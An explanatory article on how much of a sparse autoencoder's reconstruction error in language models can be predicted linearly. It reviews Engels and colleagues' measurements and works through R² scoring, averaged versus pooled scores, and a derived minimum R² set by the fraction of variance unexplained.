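# Linear predictability of sparse autoencoder error: what has been measured and what it means

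## What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct the numbers that a larger network, usually a language model, computes as it processes text. It approximates them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can name. The reconstruction is never exact, and the difference between it and the original is called the SAE error. Researchers in interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally) have mostly treated this error as something to reduce. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the error itself and found that a linear regression on the original numbers predicts a substantial part of it. This finding has several possible explanations, with different implications for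 whether a bigger SAE would remove the error.

### Activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and each layer adds another vector to it. The resulting vector at a chosen layer is called the activation, written $\mathbf{x}$. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, an activation has 768 numbers, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

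The individual numbers seldom mean anything by themselves, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. SAEs rest on a guess about where the meaning is instead, which goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, write it as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

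Each feature $i$ is a property of the text, such as being in French. It has a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the space, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly it is present on this token; $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The hypothesis also requires sparsity, meaning that on any one token nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. Sparsity allows the space to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this arrangement. With more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, so measuring along one of them also picks up a little of the features it overlaps with.

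Parts of this hypothesis are in doubt. Engels and co-authors had earlier found circular features in two language models, each of which needs more than one dimension to represent, and a weaker version of the hypothesis holds only that *some* features are linear. A sum of learned directions also may not behave like a real activation. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from an SAE's directions and found that they lacked the plateaus around real ones, the regions where a small change to the activation barely alters the model's output.

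### Encoding and decoding

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Engels and colleagues,

$$\text{hidden}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\mathbf{W}_{enc}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{dec}) + \mathbf{b}_{enc}\big)$$

$$\text{Sae}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\text{hidden}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

The hidden vector has $m$ entries, many more than the $d$ entries of $\mathbf{x}$. Each entry is a latent, and $m$ is the width of the SAE. The encoder matrix $\mathbf{W}_{enc}$ has one row per latent. The dot product of that row and the (shifted) activation, plus a bias, is the latent's pre-activation, a raw score for how well the activation matches the row. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of these scores to zero. The decoder matrix $\mathbf{W}_{dec}$ has one column per latent, and these columns form the dictionary. The reconstruction adds up the columns of the active latents,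 each multiplied by its latent's strength. A latent may or may not match a feature that the language model has.

The two choices of $\sigma$ that matter here are TopK and JumpReLU. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest scores and zeroes the rest, so every token gets exactly $k$ active latents. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of JumpReLU that gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. It leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and zeroes those below, so a difficult token can have more active latents than an easy one.

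Training adjusts the matrices, biases and thresholds to make a loss small over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\text{Sae}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2 + S(\text{hidden}(\mathbf{x})).$$

The left-hand term is the squared length of the error. The term $S$ penalises using many latents. For TopK it is zero, since $k$ already fixes the number. For JumpReLU it is a constant $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. A small change to a JumpReLU threshold usually leaves the loss unchanged, so training has no gradient to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use the scores very near the threshold to estimate how the *average* loss would change.

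Older SAEs penalised the total strength of the latents instead of their number, which pulled every strength towards zero and made the reconstruction too short. This fault is called shrinkage. An error that came only from shrinkage would be a scaled-down copy of the activation, so it would be trivial to predict from the activation. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have much less shrinkage.

The average number of active latents per token is L0. The SAE error is $\mathbf{x}-\text{Sae}(\mathbf{x})$, a vector with as many entries as the activation. To express its size on a common scale, researchers divide the variance of the error by the variance of the activations, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than answering with the average activation every time. (Many authors report a "normalised mean squared error", which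 is the same quantity as long as the error averages to zero.)

For a given width and training method, an SAE with a smaller L0 generally has a larger error. In preliminary runs on a four-layer model, reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an SAE with 131,072 latents had a normalised error of 0.10 at an L0 of about 82. Reducing the L0 to about 9 raised the error to 0.25.

### A worked example

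An SAE for a model with two-dimensional activations might have four latents pointing along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with zero biases and encoder rows equal to the decoder columns. The activation (3, 1) then produces the scores 3, −3, 1 and −1. TopK with $k=1$ keeps only the 3, so the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 1).

JumpReLU with every threshold at 2 gives the same result. With every threshold at 0.5, the score of 1 also passes, so the reconstruction is exactly (3, 1) and L0 rises from 1 to 2.

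FVU is calculated over a set of activations. Suppose the model produces the eight activations (±3, ±1) and (±1, ±3) equally often. TopK with $k=1$ drops the smaller coordinate each time, so the error always has a squared length of 1. Each activation has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10. The errors and activations both average to zero, so the FVU is the ratio of their squared lengths, 1/10.

### Predicting one vector from another

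Given many pairs of an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and an error $\mathbf{e}$, linear regression finds the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ and constant vector $\mathbf{c}$ that minimize the total squared distance between $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{e}$. Each entry of the predicted error is then a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, with no thresholds or conditions.

The usual score is R²:

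$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the prediction}}{\text{variance of the quantity predicted}}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the rule does no better than a constant guess. When the target is a vector, Engels and colleagues average the scores for its entries. They compute the scores on held-out activations, which were not used to find $\mathbf{B}$. For GPT-2 small, $\mathbf{B}$ would have 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000. With too few tokens, a rule that flexible will fit chance patterns in the sample. Those patterns don't recur in new data, so the rule can score below zero there.

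In the example with eight activations, the best linear rule predicts that the error is one tenth of the activation. For (3, 1) it predicts (0.3, 0.1), but the true error is (0, 1). The difference is (−0.3, 0.9), which has a squared length of 0.9, and by symmetry the squared length is the same for the other seven activations. So R² is 1 − 0.9/1 = 0.1. This equals the FVU here, but the two measure different things and generally differ. A nonlinear rule predicts the error exactly for all eight activations by keeping the coordinate closer to zero and setting the other to zero. No linear map can reproduce this rule, because it depends on comparing the two coordinates.

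### Why the error became a subject

The error matters because leaving it out makes the model worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the real activations. The SAE scored 98.2% on an older metric, which compares the resulting damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. But the patched model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

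One might hope to fix this by making SAEs wider. The same team measured how the normalised error $L$ falls as the number of latents $n$ grows, and the curve that fitted best had two parts:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k).$$

The term containing $n$ is a power law, which drops by a fixed percentage each time the width doubles. $B(k)$ is a floor that does not depend on the width. With the constants that Gao and colleagues published and $k=64$, each doubling cuts the power-law term by about 12%, and the floor is about 0.19. The two terms are about equal at 131,072 latents. By 16 million latents, the power-law term is down to about 0.07, and the floor makes up most of the remaining error.

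The floor is a constant in a fitted curve, which is weaker evidence than a measured limit, and it comes from a single layer, as *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out. Whether it persists at greater widths is a separate question. Gao and colleagues were not sure there should be a floor. They suggested, as one possibility, that activations contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. Engels and colleagues started from this suggestion but stated it somewhat more firmly than Gao and colleagues had.

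An earlier experiment had already suggested that SAE error differs from random noise. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For comparison, he moved each activation the same distance in a random direction. At every layer, the KL divergence was about 2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstructions as for the random changes. Anthropic's summary concluded that SAEs seemed to make systematic errors.

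The comparison is unfair because activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, and a step in a uniformly random direction is largely along directions that have little effect on the later layers. In the same set of updates from Anthropic, Jack Lindsey had made the same point about a similar control in his own experiment. A fairer random step would follow the way activations themselves vary.

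Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that moving a GPT-2 activation towards another real activation changed the model's output more than moving it towards a random vector with matching statistics. They did not test SAE errors, and their method was flawed because moving towards another activation means subtracting the starting one, which has a large effect by itself. Lee and Heimersheim removed this effect by stepping along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with the same covariance, and then reran Gurnee's test. The gap Gurnee found remained against uniformly random steps but mostly closed against the new ones. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the covariance-matched steps had nearly the same effect, but the match varied considerably from layer to layer. Engels and colleagues' summary that the effect disappears is therefore a bit too strong,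 though a poor baseline does seem to explain most of it. Heimersheim has since added a note to his report with Mendel saying he is less confident in its result on directions.

So SAE errors do roughly the harm one would expect from a perturbation of the same length in the directions in which activations normally vary. This result describes the errors as a group and doesn't show whether the error on a particular token is related to that token's activation. Shuffling the errors among tokens, for example, would preserve their overall distribution of directions but remove any relation to the activations.

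Regression can tell these cases apart. The error is always a function of the input, because the SAE computes its output from $\mathbf{x}$ alone. But a linear map may capture very little of that function, as the small example showed. If the error were noise unrelated to the input, the best prediction would be a constant, and a regression on the input would predict none of the error's variation.

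## Three regressions and what they found

Engels and colleagues ran this kind of regression on three language models and found that it predicts much better than a constant does. They posted the work as a preprint in October 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025. They measured how well a linear rule predicts the size of the error on each token, how well it predicts the error vector itself, and how much of the activation is still missing after adding the linear prediction to the SAE's reconstruction. The third measurement reuses the rule fitted for the error vector, so it is more a calculation than a separate regression.

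### The data

The models were Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where "B" stands for billion parameters. For the main measurements, Engels and colleagues used existing SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope for the Gemma models and Llama Scope for Llama. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs. At some layers it has many SAEs with different widths and L0 values, so one can compare how the error changes with either property. Most of these comparisons use layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model.

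The text came from the Pile, a large public collection of documents, with copyrighted material removed. Engels and colleagues ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the model. They dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each because Gemma Scope had found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, and a regression that merely detected a token's position would not be very interesting. That left about 824 tokens per passage, or roughly 247,000 activations in total. They fitted the regressions on a random 150,000 of these and calculated R² on the other 97,000.

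Scores of 50% or 90% are too high to come from ordinary overfitting. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so a linear rule for a single quantity has 3,584 weights and a constant, with about 40 training activations per parameter. If the target were pure noise, a regression of this size would score about −2% on new data.

Engels and colleagues split the data randomly by activation rather than by passage, so nearly every test activation has neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Tokens in one passage share a topic and a style, and 3,584 weights are enough to learn something about which of 300 passages a token belongs to. Holding out whole passages would have been a stricter test. It would probably have lowered the scores a little, though a large drop seems unlikely.

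### The size of the error

The rule for the size is a linear probe, meaning a single weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. Writing $\mathbf{e}$ for the SAE error, the fit chooses the weights $\mathbf{a}$ and the constant $a_0$ to minimise

$$\text{mean of }\Big(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x} + a_0 - \|\mathbf{e}\|_2^2\Big)^2 .$$

The target $\|\mathbf{e}\|_2^2$ is the squared length of the error, which Engels and colleagues usually call the error norm. It is one number per token and contains no information about the error's direction.

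A high R² means that tokens with large errors differ, on average, from tokens with small errors along some direction in the activation space. It is not obvious in advance that such a direction exists. Suppose that every activation had a mirror image on the opposite side of the average activation, equally common and with an error of the same length. Any weighted sum that was above average for one would be below average for the other by the same amount, so the best linear prediction would be a constant, with an R² of zero.

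At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the probe explains between 86% and 95% of the variance in the squared norm for every combination of width and L0 in Gemma Scope. Across all the models and SAE collections, the range is 70% to 95%. In their abstract, Engels and colleagues say that more than 90% of the norm can be predicted, which fairly describes many of the layer 20 SAEs but not the whole range.

The phrase "90% of the norm" can mislead, because the 90% is a share of the token-to-token variation in the squared norm around its average. Suppose the squared norm averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. Always guessing 100 gives an R² of zero, even though the typical miss of 20 is only 20% of the average. An R² of 95%, the top of the published range, reduces the typical miss to about 4.5. An R² of 70%, the bottom of the range, reduces it to about 11, which is more than twice as large.

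The error norm might be predictable for mundane reasons. Longer activations might have longer errors. Some tokens might be hard to reconstruct wherever they appear, or the error might be large where the language model predicts the text poorly. The number of latents that a JumpReLU SAE uses on a token might also indicate how hard the token was to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues tested each explanation by replacing the activation in the regression with its norm, the token's identity, the model's loss on that token or the number of active latents. They did this across the layers of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents and an L0 near 60.

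All four did significantly worse than the full activation, except in the first few layers, where token identity predicts the error norm better than the activation does. Engels and colleagues did not find this surprising, since earlier work suggests that very early layers mostly process each token by itself. In later layers the activation contains much more information about the context, and the probe's advantage over token identity means that context also affects the size of the SAE's error.

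The comparison is slightly uneven because three of the four baselines use one number as input, while the activation has 3,584. A linear fit on the activation's norm can also miss a curved relationship. So the baselines only rule out each of these quantities, used linearly and on its own, as the explanation. A regression on all four together might close some of the gap.

The probe scores low in the first few layers, so the published range of 70% to 95% probably applies to the layers used for the main comparisons, not to every layer of the three models.

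### The error vector

For the error vector, the regression fits the linear map $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}$ described earlier. In Gemma 2 9B, $\mathbf{B}$ has 3,584 × 3,584 entries, or nearly 13 million. But each row is a separate regression for one entry of the error, fit on the same 150,000 activations, so the point about overfitting still holds.

Here the range of scores is much wider.

| What the regression predicts | Summary in the abstract | Layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B | All models and SAE collections |
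|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error norm | more than 90% | 86–95% | 70–95% |
| Error vector | about half | 30–72% | 15–72% |

"About half" is a reasonable middle value for layer 20 of the 9B model, but it doesn't describe every SAE. If the scores were shares of the total variance, subtracting the prediction at the top of the range, where R² is 72%, would leave an error about 53% as long as the original, taking the root mean square over tokens. At the bottom of the range, where R² is 15%, the remaining error would be about 92% as long.

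Engels and colleagues also checked that $\mathbf{B}$ is not merely correcting for shrinkage.

The "if" in the calculation from R² to length is needed because the published score is a plain average over the entries of the error. Shi and colleagues point out that this average is not automatically the share of the total variance that the regression explains. If entry $j$ of the error has variance $v_j$ and the regression scores $R_j^2$ on it, the two quantities are

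$$R^2_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} R_j^2, \qquad R^2_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_j v_j R_j^2}{\sum_j v_j} .$$

Averaging gives every entry the same weight, while pooling weights each entry by its variance. For example, an error might have two entries with variances of 9 and 1. If the regression scores 80% on the first and 20% on the second, the average is 50%, but the pooled score is (9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/10, or 74%. If the scores are swapped, the pooled score falls to 26% but the average is still 50%, so the summary "about half" would fit both errors.

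The two scores agree if all the entries have the same variance, or more generally if the high-variance entries are neither easier nor harder to predict than the rest. The entries of a language model's activation can differ enormously in size, so we can't safely assume equal variances. The published averages can't be converted from one score to the other, because the conversion requires the score and variance of every entry.

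The average R² also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the activation space, so that each new entry is a mixture of the old ones, doesn't change the lengths of the errors or the misses. The pooled R² therefore stays the same, but the average generally changes. Engels and colleagues used the model's own axes, which is the natural choice, but the length of an error doesn't depend on them.

A few directions with very high variance can dominate a pooled R². *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that in the extreme case where all the activations lie along one line, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct them perfectly, including pairs whose active directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. An SAE can therefore get an excellent FVU from one large direction while its dictionary remains almost arbitrary. It would be best to report both the averaged and the pooled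 R², and the code for one needs only a small change to produce the other.

### Linear error and nonlinear error

The regression divides the SAE error on each token into two vectors:

$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{linear}} = \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}, \qquad \mathbf{e}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \mathbf{e} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{linear}} .$$

The linear error is the part that the best linear map predicts, and the nonlinear error is whatever remains. (In one passage Engels and colleagues print these definitions with the names exchanged, but their experiments use them as given here.)

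To see how much of the activation is beyond the reach of both the SAE and the linear map, they added the linear prediction to the reconstruction and measured the variance still missing. This is the nonlinear FVU:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(\mathbf{x},\ \text{Sae}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c}\big) .$$

This $R^2$ measures how well the sum predicts the activation $\mathbf{x}$, not the error. Subtracting the sum from $\mathbf{x}$ leaves the nonlinear error, so the nonlinear FVU is the variance of the nonlinear error divided by the variance of the activations.

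A least-squares fit leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with its prediction, so the variances of the two parts add up to the variance of the whole error. With the pooled R² from the regression on the error vector, this gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \text{FVU}\times(1-R^2_{\text{pooled}}),$$

and the linear error accounts for the remaining $\text{FVU}\times R^2_{\text{pooled}}$. In the earlier example with eight activations, the FVU and R² were both 0.1, so the nonlinear FVU is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the linear part is 0.01. With averaged scores the formula is only approximate. For a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues report that the linear and nonlinear errors are about equal in norm.

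There is another way to write the nonlinear error that makes its meaning clearer. The error is $\mathbf{x}-\text{Sae}(\mathbf{x})$, and a linear map can predict the $\mathbf{x}$ in it perfectly by copying it. All the difficulty is in predicting $\text{Sae}(\mathbf{x})$. Let $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{m}$ be the best linear approximation to the SAE's output. Then

$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{linear}} = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{M}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{m}), \qquad \mathbf{e}_{\text{nonlinear}} = (\mathbf{M}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{m}) - \text{Sae}(\mathbf{x}) .$$

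The nonlinear error is therefore the difference between the SAE's output and its best linear approximation. In the example, the SAE turned (3, 1) into (3, 0). The best linear approximation multiplies every activation by 0.9, which gives (2.7, 0.9). Subtracting the SAE's output from this leaves (−0.3, 0.9), the same remainder as before.

A small nonlinear FVU therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE is good. It can be small because the SAE reconstructs activations well, or because the SAE reconstructs them badly but behaves almost like a linear map. The sum $\text{Sae}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}$ is also not a better SAE that somebody could use, because the added term draws on every entry of the activation, and the sum loses the sparsity that was the reason for training an SAE.

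The name "nonlinear" can also mislead. This part of the error is what a linear map from the activation fails to predict. It need not consist of nonlinear features of the language model, as Shi and colleagues caution. TopK and JumpReLU are themselves nonlinear, and in the small example this nonlinearity was the only source of nonlinear error, since the activations had no hidden structure.

### What happens when L0 rises

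At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that as L0 rises and the total error shrinks, the R² for the error norm increases, while the R² for the error vector decreases. The nonlinear FVU decreases too. (Greater width lowers both R² scores but hardly changes the nonlinear FVU at a fixed L0.)

The size of the error becomes more predictable while the error itself becomes less so. This is possible because neither kind of predictability implies the other. Suppose a one-dimensional activation takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the error is always a tenth of the activation. A linear rule predicts the error perfectly. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04. By symmetry, the best linear rule for predicting them is a constant, so the R² for the squared norm is zero.

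The opposite can also happen. Suppose the error switches between two opposite directions in a way unrelated to any weighted sum of the activation's entries, but its squared length grows linearly along some direction in the activation space. A linear probe would predict the squared length perfectly, but a linear map could not predict the error vector at all.

R² for the vector can also fall while the nonlinear error shrinks, because R² measures only the linearly predictable share of the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SAE with a low L0 has an FVU of 0.30 and a pooled R² of 60%. Its linear error then accounts for 0.18 of the activations' variance and its nonlinear error for 0.12. If another SAE of the same width has a higher L0, an FVU of 0.15 and an R² of 40%, its linear and nonlinear errors account for 0.06 and 0.09. Both errors are smaller in the second SAE, but R² is lower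 because the linear error shrinks by a larger proportion.

The published trends have this same form. If the nonlinear FVU and the vector's R² both fall, the linear error must be falling faster than the nonlinear error (strictly, this again assumes pooled scores). So extra active latents reduce both parts, but they are better at removing the part that a linear map can predict. It is also risky to compare the R² of two SAEs without giving their L0 and FVU, because the SAE with the more predictable error may simply reconstruct less of the activation.

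### Which models and SAEs these results cover

The original results cover three models of between two and nine billion parameters and two SAE collections, all released in 2024. The detailed comparisons over width and L0 come from one main layer in each of the two Gemma models. The results therefore provide substantial evidence about Gemma Scope but less about SAEs in general.

Searches of arXiv up to October 2026 found only one repeat of these measurements, also on Gemma 2. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) made all three measurements at layer 20, comparing Gemma Scope with JumpReLU SAEs they trained on medical text.

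Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection of SAEs, would allow a broader test. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the collection, which Google released in 2025, as covering the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The same searches returned no regression of SAE error on the activation for Gemma Scope 2. The test would take little compute, since the SAEs are already public and the original experiment used only 300 passages of text. It would show whether the ranges hold at 27 billion parameters, three times the size of the largest model Engels and colleagues examined.

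## The view that lossy reconstruction makes error predictable

We may learn little about language models from these scores. If an SAE minimises squared error, a linear map can partly predict its error whatever the activations contain, and a worse reconstruction always makes that error more predictable. On this view, an R² of 50% for the error vector is interesting only after we subtract the part that any lossy reconstruction would produce.

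A short calculation gives a minimum for that part. The inequality and the formulas that follow from it are derived algebraically from the definitions of SAE error, FVU and R², and are not published results.

### The linear part of the SAE's output

As noted earlier, the nonlinear error is the best linear approximation to the SAE's output, $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{m}$, minus the output itself, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. This identity holds for any function that maps a vector to another of the same dimension, whether or not the SAE is sparse or the language model has features.

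Engineers use the same split to describe distortion. *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems* (2020) writes the output of a nonlinear function as a scaled copy of the input plus distortion uncorrelated with the input. *Network-Controlled Repeaters Under Power Amplifier Non-linearities* (2026) applies the vector version to radio signals. In this version, the scale factor is a matrix equal to the covariance between output and input multiplied by the inverse of the input's covariance, which is also the formula for $\mathbf{M}$.

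A regression on the SAE's output, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, predicts half of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues point out that this isn't surprising, since $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is one of the terms of that error.

A high R² can mean little, as a purely linear autoencoder shows. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) analyses one that projects each activation onto $k$ directions. Reconstruction is best when these are the $k$ directions with the most variance. The autoencoder drops the rest of the activation, which a linear map can predict perfectly. If the activations have two uncorrelated directions with variances 4 and 1 and the autoencoder keeps the first, the FVU is 1/5 and the R² is 1. Keeping the second instead would raise the FVU to 4/5, but the R² would still be 1.

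### A minimum for R²

An SAE is not linear, so its R² can be well below 1, but it can't be arbitrarily low if the error and the reconstruction are uncorrelated. We measure $\mathbf{x}$, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ from their averages, so that the constants disappear, and write $E$ for an average over tokens. In this notation, the error and the reconstruction are uncorrelated when $E[\mathbf{e}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}}]=0$.

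A well-trained decoder should leave an error that is nearly uncorrelated with the reconstruction. For given latent strengths, the decoder is a linear regression from the strengths to the activation. The error of a least-squares regression is uncorrelated with each of its inputs, and therefore with the reconstruction, which is a weighted sum of them. The sparsity terms for TopK and JumpReLU don't depend on the decoder matrix, so training adjusts that matrix only to reduce the squared error.

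Now $\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$, so

$$E[\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x}] = E[\mathbf{e}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}}] + E\|\mathbf{e}\|^2 = E\|\mathbf{e}\|^2 .$$

The activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error, which are uncorrelated. A regression on the activation therefore has the error in its input, mixed with the reconstruction.

The nonlinear error is uncorrelated with $\mathbf{x}$, so $E[\mathbf{e}_{\text{linear}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]$ also equals $E\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large such an average product can be:

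$$E\|\mathbf{e}\|^2 = E[\mathbf{e}_{\text{linear}}\cdot\mathbf{x}] \le \sqrt{E\|\mathbf{e}_{\text{linear}}\|^2\;E\|\mathbf{x}\|^2} .$$

Squaring both sides and dividing by $E\|\mathbf{e}\|^2\,E\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$ gives

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{E\|\mathbf{e}\|^2}{E\|\mathbf{x}\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{E\|\mathbf{e}_{\text{linear}}\|^2}{E\|\mathbf{e}\|^2} = R^2_{\text{pooled}} .$$

So an SAE with an FVU of 0.3 must have a pooled R² of at least 0.3, even if its dictionary is complete. Even the crude rule of predicting the error as FVU times the activation reaches this minimum. In the earlier example with eight activations, this was also the best rule. The predicted error was a tenth of the activation, and the FVU and R² were both 0.1.

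The minimum conflicts with an assumption Engels and colleagues make when they interpret their results. They model the SAE error as the sum of absent features (features with no latent), a dense component that no sparse sum can represent, and introduced error, which the SAE makes on features it has learned. They assume that no part of the introduced error is a linear function of the activation. They note that if this assumption is wrong, their method will underestimate the introduced error and overestimate the dense component.

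It must be wrong to some extent. If an SAE has learned every feature and there is no dense component, all its error is introduced error, but R² still can't be below the FVU. The eight activations are an example, if we take the four latents to be the model's true features. The SAE has a latent for every feature and only drops the weaker of two active latents, yet a tenth of the variance of its error is linearly predictable. The discrepancy is small when the FVU is small, because the linearly predictable error must be at least FVU² of the activations' variance, which is 1% for an FVU of 0.1 and 9% for an FVU of 0.3.

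### Uneven reconstruction raises R² above the minimum

An SAE that loses the same fraction of the variance in every direction can have an R² equal to its FVU. If it reconstructs some directions better than others, R² is higher.

In the earlier example of two uncorrelated directions with variances 4 and 1, suppose the SAE leaves 10% of the variance unexplained in the first direction and 90% in the second. The error variance is then 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so the FVU is 1.3/5 = 0.26. Suppose also that the error in each direction is uncorrelated with the activation in the other. The best linear rule then predicts the error as 0.1 times the activation in the first direction and 0.9 times the activation in the second. Its predictions have a variance of 0.01 × 4 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.85, so R² is 0.85/1.3, or about 0.65. If the SAE instead leaves 26% of the variance unexplained in each direction, the FVU is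 still 0.26, but R² is only 0.26.

Write $u_j$ for the fraction of direction $j$ that the SAE leaves unexplained, and average over the directions with each one weighted by its share of the variance. The FVU is the average of the $u_j$, and

$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} - \text{FVU} = \frac{\text{variance of } u_j \text{ across directions}}{\text{FVU}} .$$

This formula assumes, as the example does, that errors in one direction are unrelated to the activation in the other directions. In general, the excess is the mean squared length of $\mathbf{e}_{\text{linear}} - \text{FVU}\,\mathbf{x}$ divided by the mean squared length of the error. It measures how far the best linear prediction is from a scaled-down copy of the activation.

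Some unevenness is normal for a lossy reconstruction. Training on squared error favors capturing high-variance directions in an SAE, just as it does in the linear autoencoder. A useful benchmark from information theory is the best possible code for Gaussian data, which have no sparse features. For a fixed amount of information, this code leaves the same absolute error in every direction it encodes and ignores directions whose variance is below that error. Low-variance directions therefore lose a larger fraction of their variance. In the two-direction example, an error of 0.65 in each direction means losing 16% of the variance in the first and 65% in the second.

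| How the code treats variances of 4 and 1 | Lost from each | FVU | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fractions lost | 26%, 26% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Optimal code for Gaussian data | 16%, 65% | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Very uneven losses | 10%, 90% | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Linear autoencoder keeping one direction | 0%, 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 |

This is the strongest argument for the deflationary view. In the second row, R² is more than 1.5 times the minimum, even though the data have no features for a dictionary to miss and no structure beyond two variances. Real activations have thousands of directions with very different variances, so the same effect could be substantial there.

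The minimum also explains an odd result in an appendix by Engels and colleagues. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space, with about 100 directions active at a time. They masked some directions, treating the rest as the reconstruction and the masked part as the error, so the setup had no noise or encoder mistakes. They expected the share of variance explained by the reconstruction plus a linear prediction of the error to follow a straight line as they masked more directions. Instead, it followed a parabola with its lowest point in the middle. Engels and colleagues suggested that random directions lack some of the structure of real SAE directions.

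Random directions are spread about evenly, so masking them removes roughly the same fraction $f$ of the variance in every direction of the space. That makes both the FVU and R² about $f$. The linear prediction leaves about $f(1-f)$ of the variance missing, so the reconstruction and the prediction together explain about $1-f(1-f)$, a parabola that is lowest at $f=1/2$. (Engels and colleagues made some directions much more common than others, so these formulas would match their experiment only approximately.) The error in this experiment consisted entirely of missing directions, yet a linear map could achieve little more than the minimum R². Absent features therefore do not guarantee a high R². They raise it above the minimum only if they lie largely in directions that the SAE otherwise reconstructs less well.

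A linear map can separate the missing directions from the learned ones only where the missing ones cluster in parts of the space that the learned ones hardly cover.

### How much of the measured R² is the minimum

For the Gemma Scope layer 20 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60, the linear and nonlinear errors are about equal in norm, which puts the pooled R² near 0.5. Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the FVU of the layer 20 SAEs, and at 16,384 latents it gives an FVU of about 0.31. The minimum would then account for about three-fifths of the R², leaving about 0.19 for uneven reconstruction to explain. These estimates rely on a fitted curve and the words "approximately equal", so the second decimal place isn't reliable.

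The view also predicts the observed trend. A higher L0 or a greater width lowers the FVU and therefore the minimum R² for the error vector, and the measured R² falls in both cases. The R² of 15% at the low end of the published range would need no further explanation if that SAE's FVU were also about 0.15.

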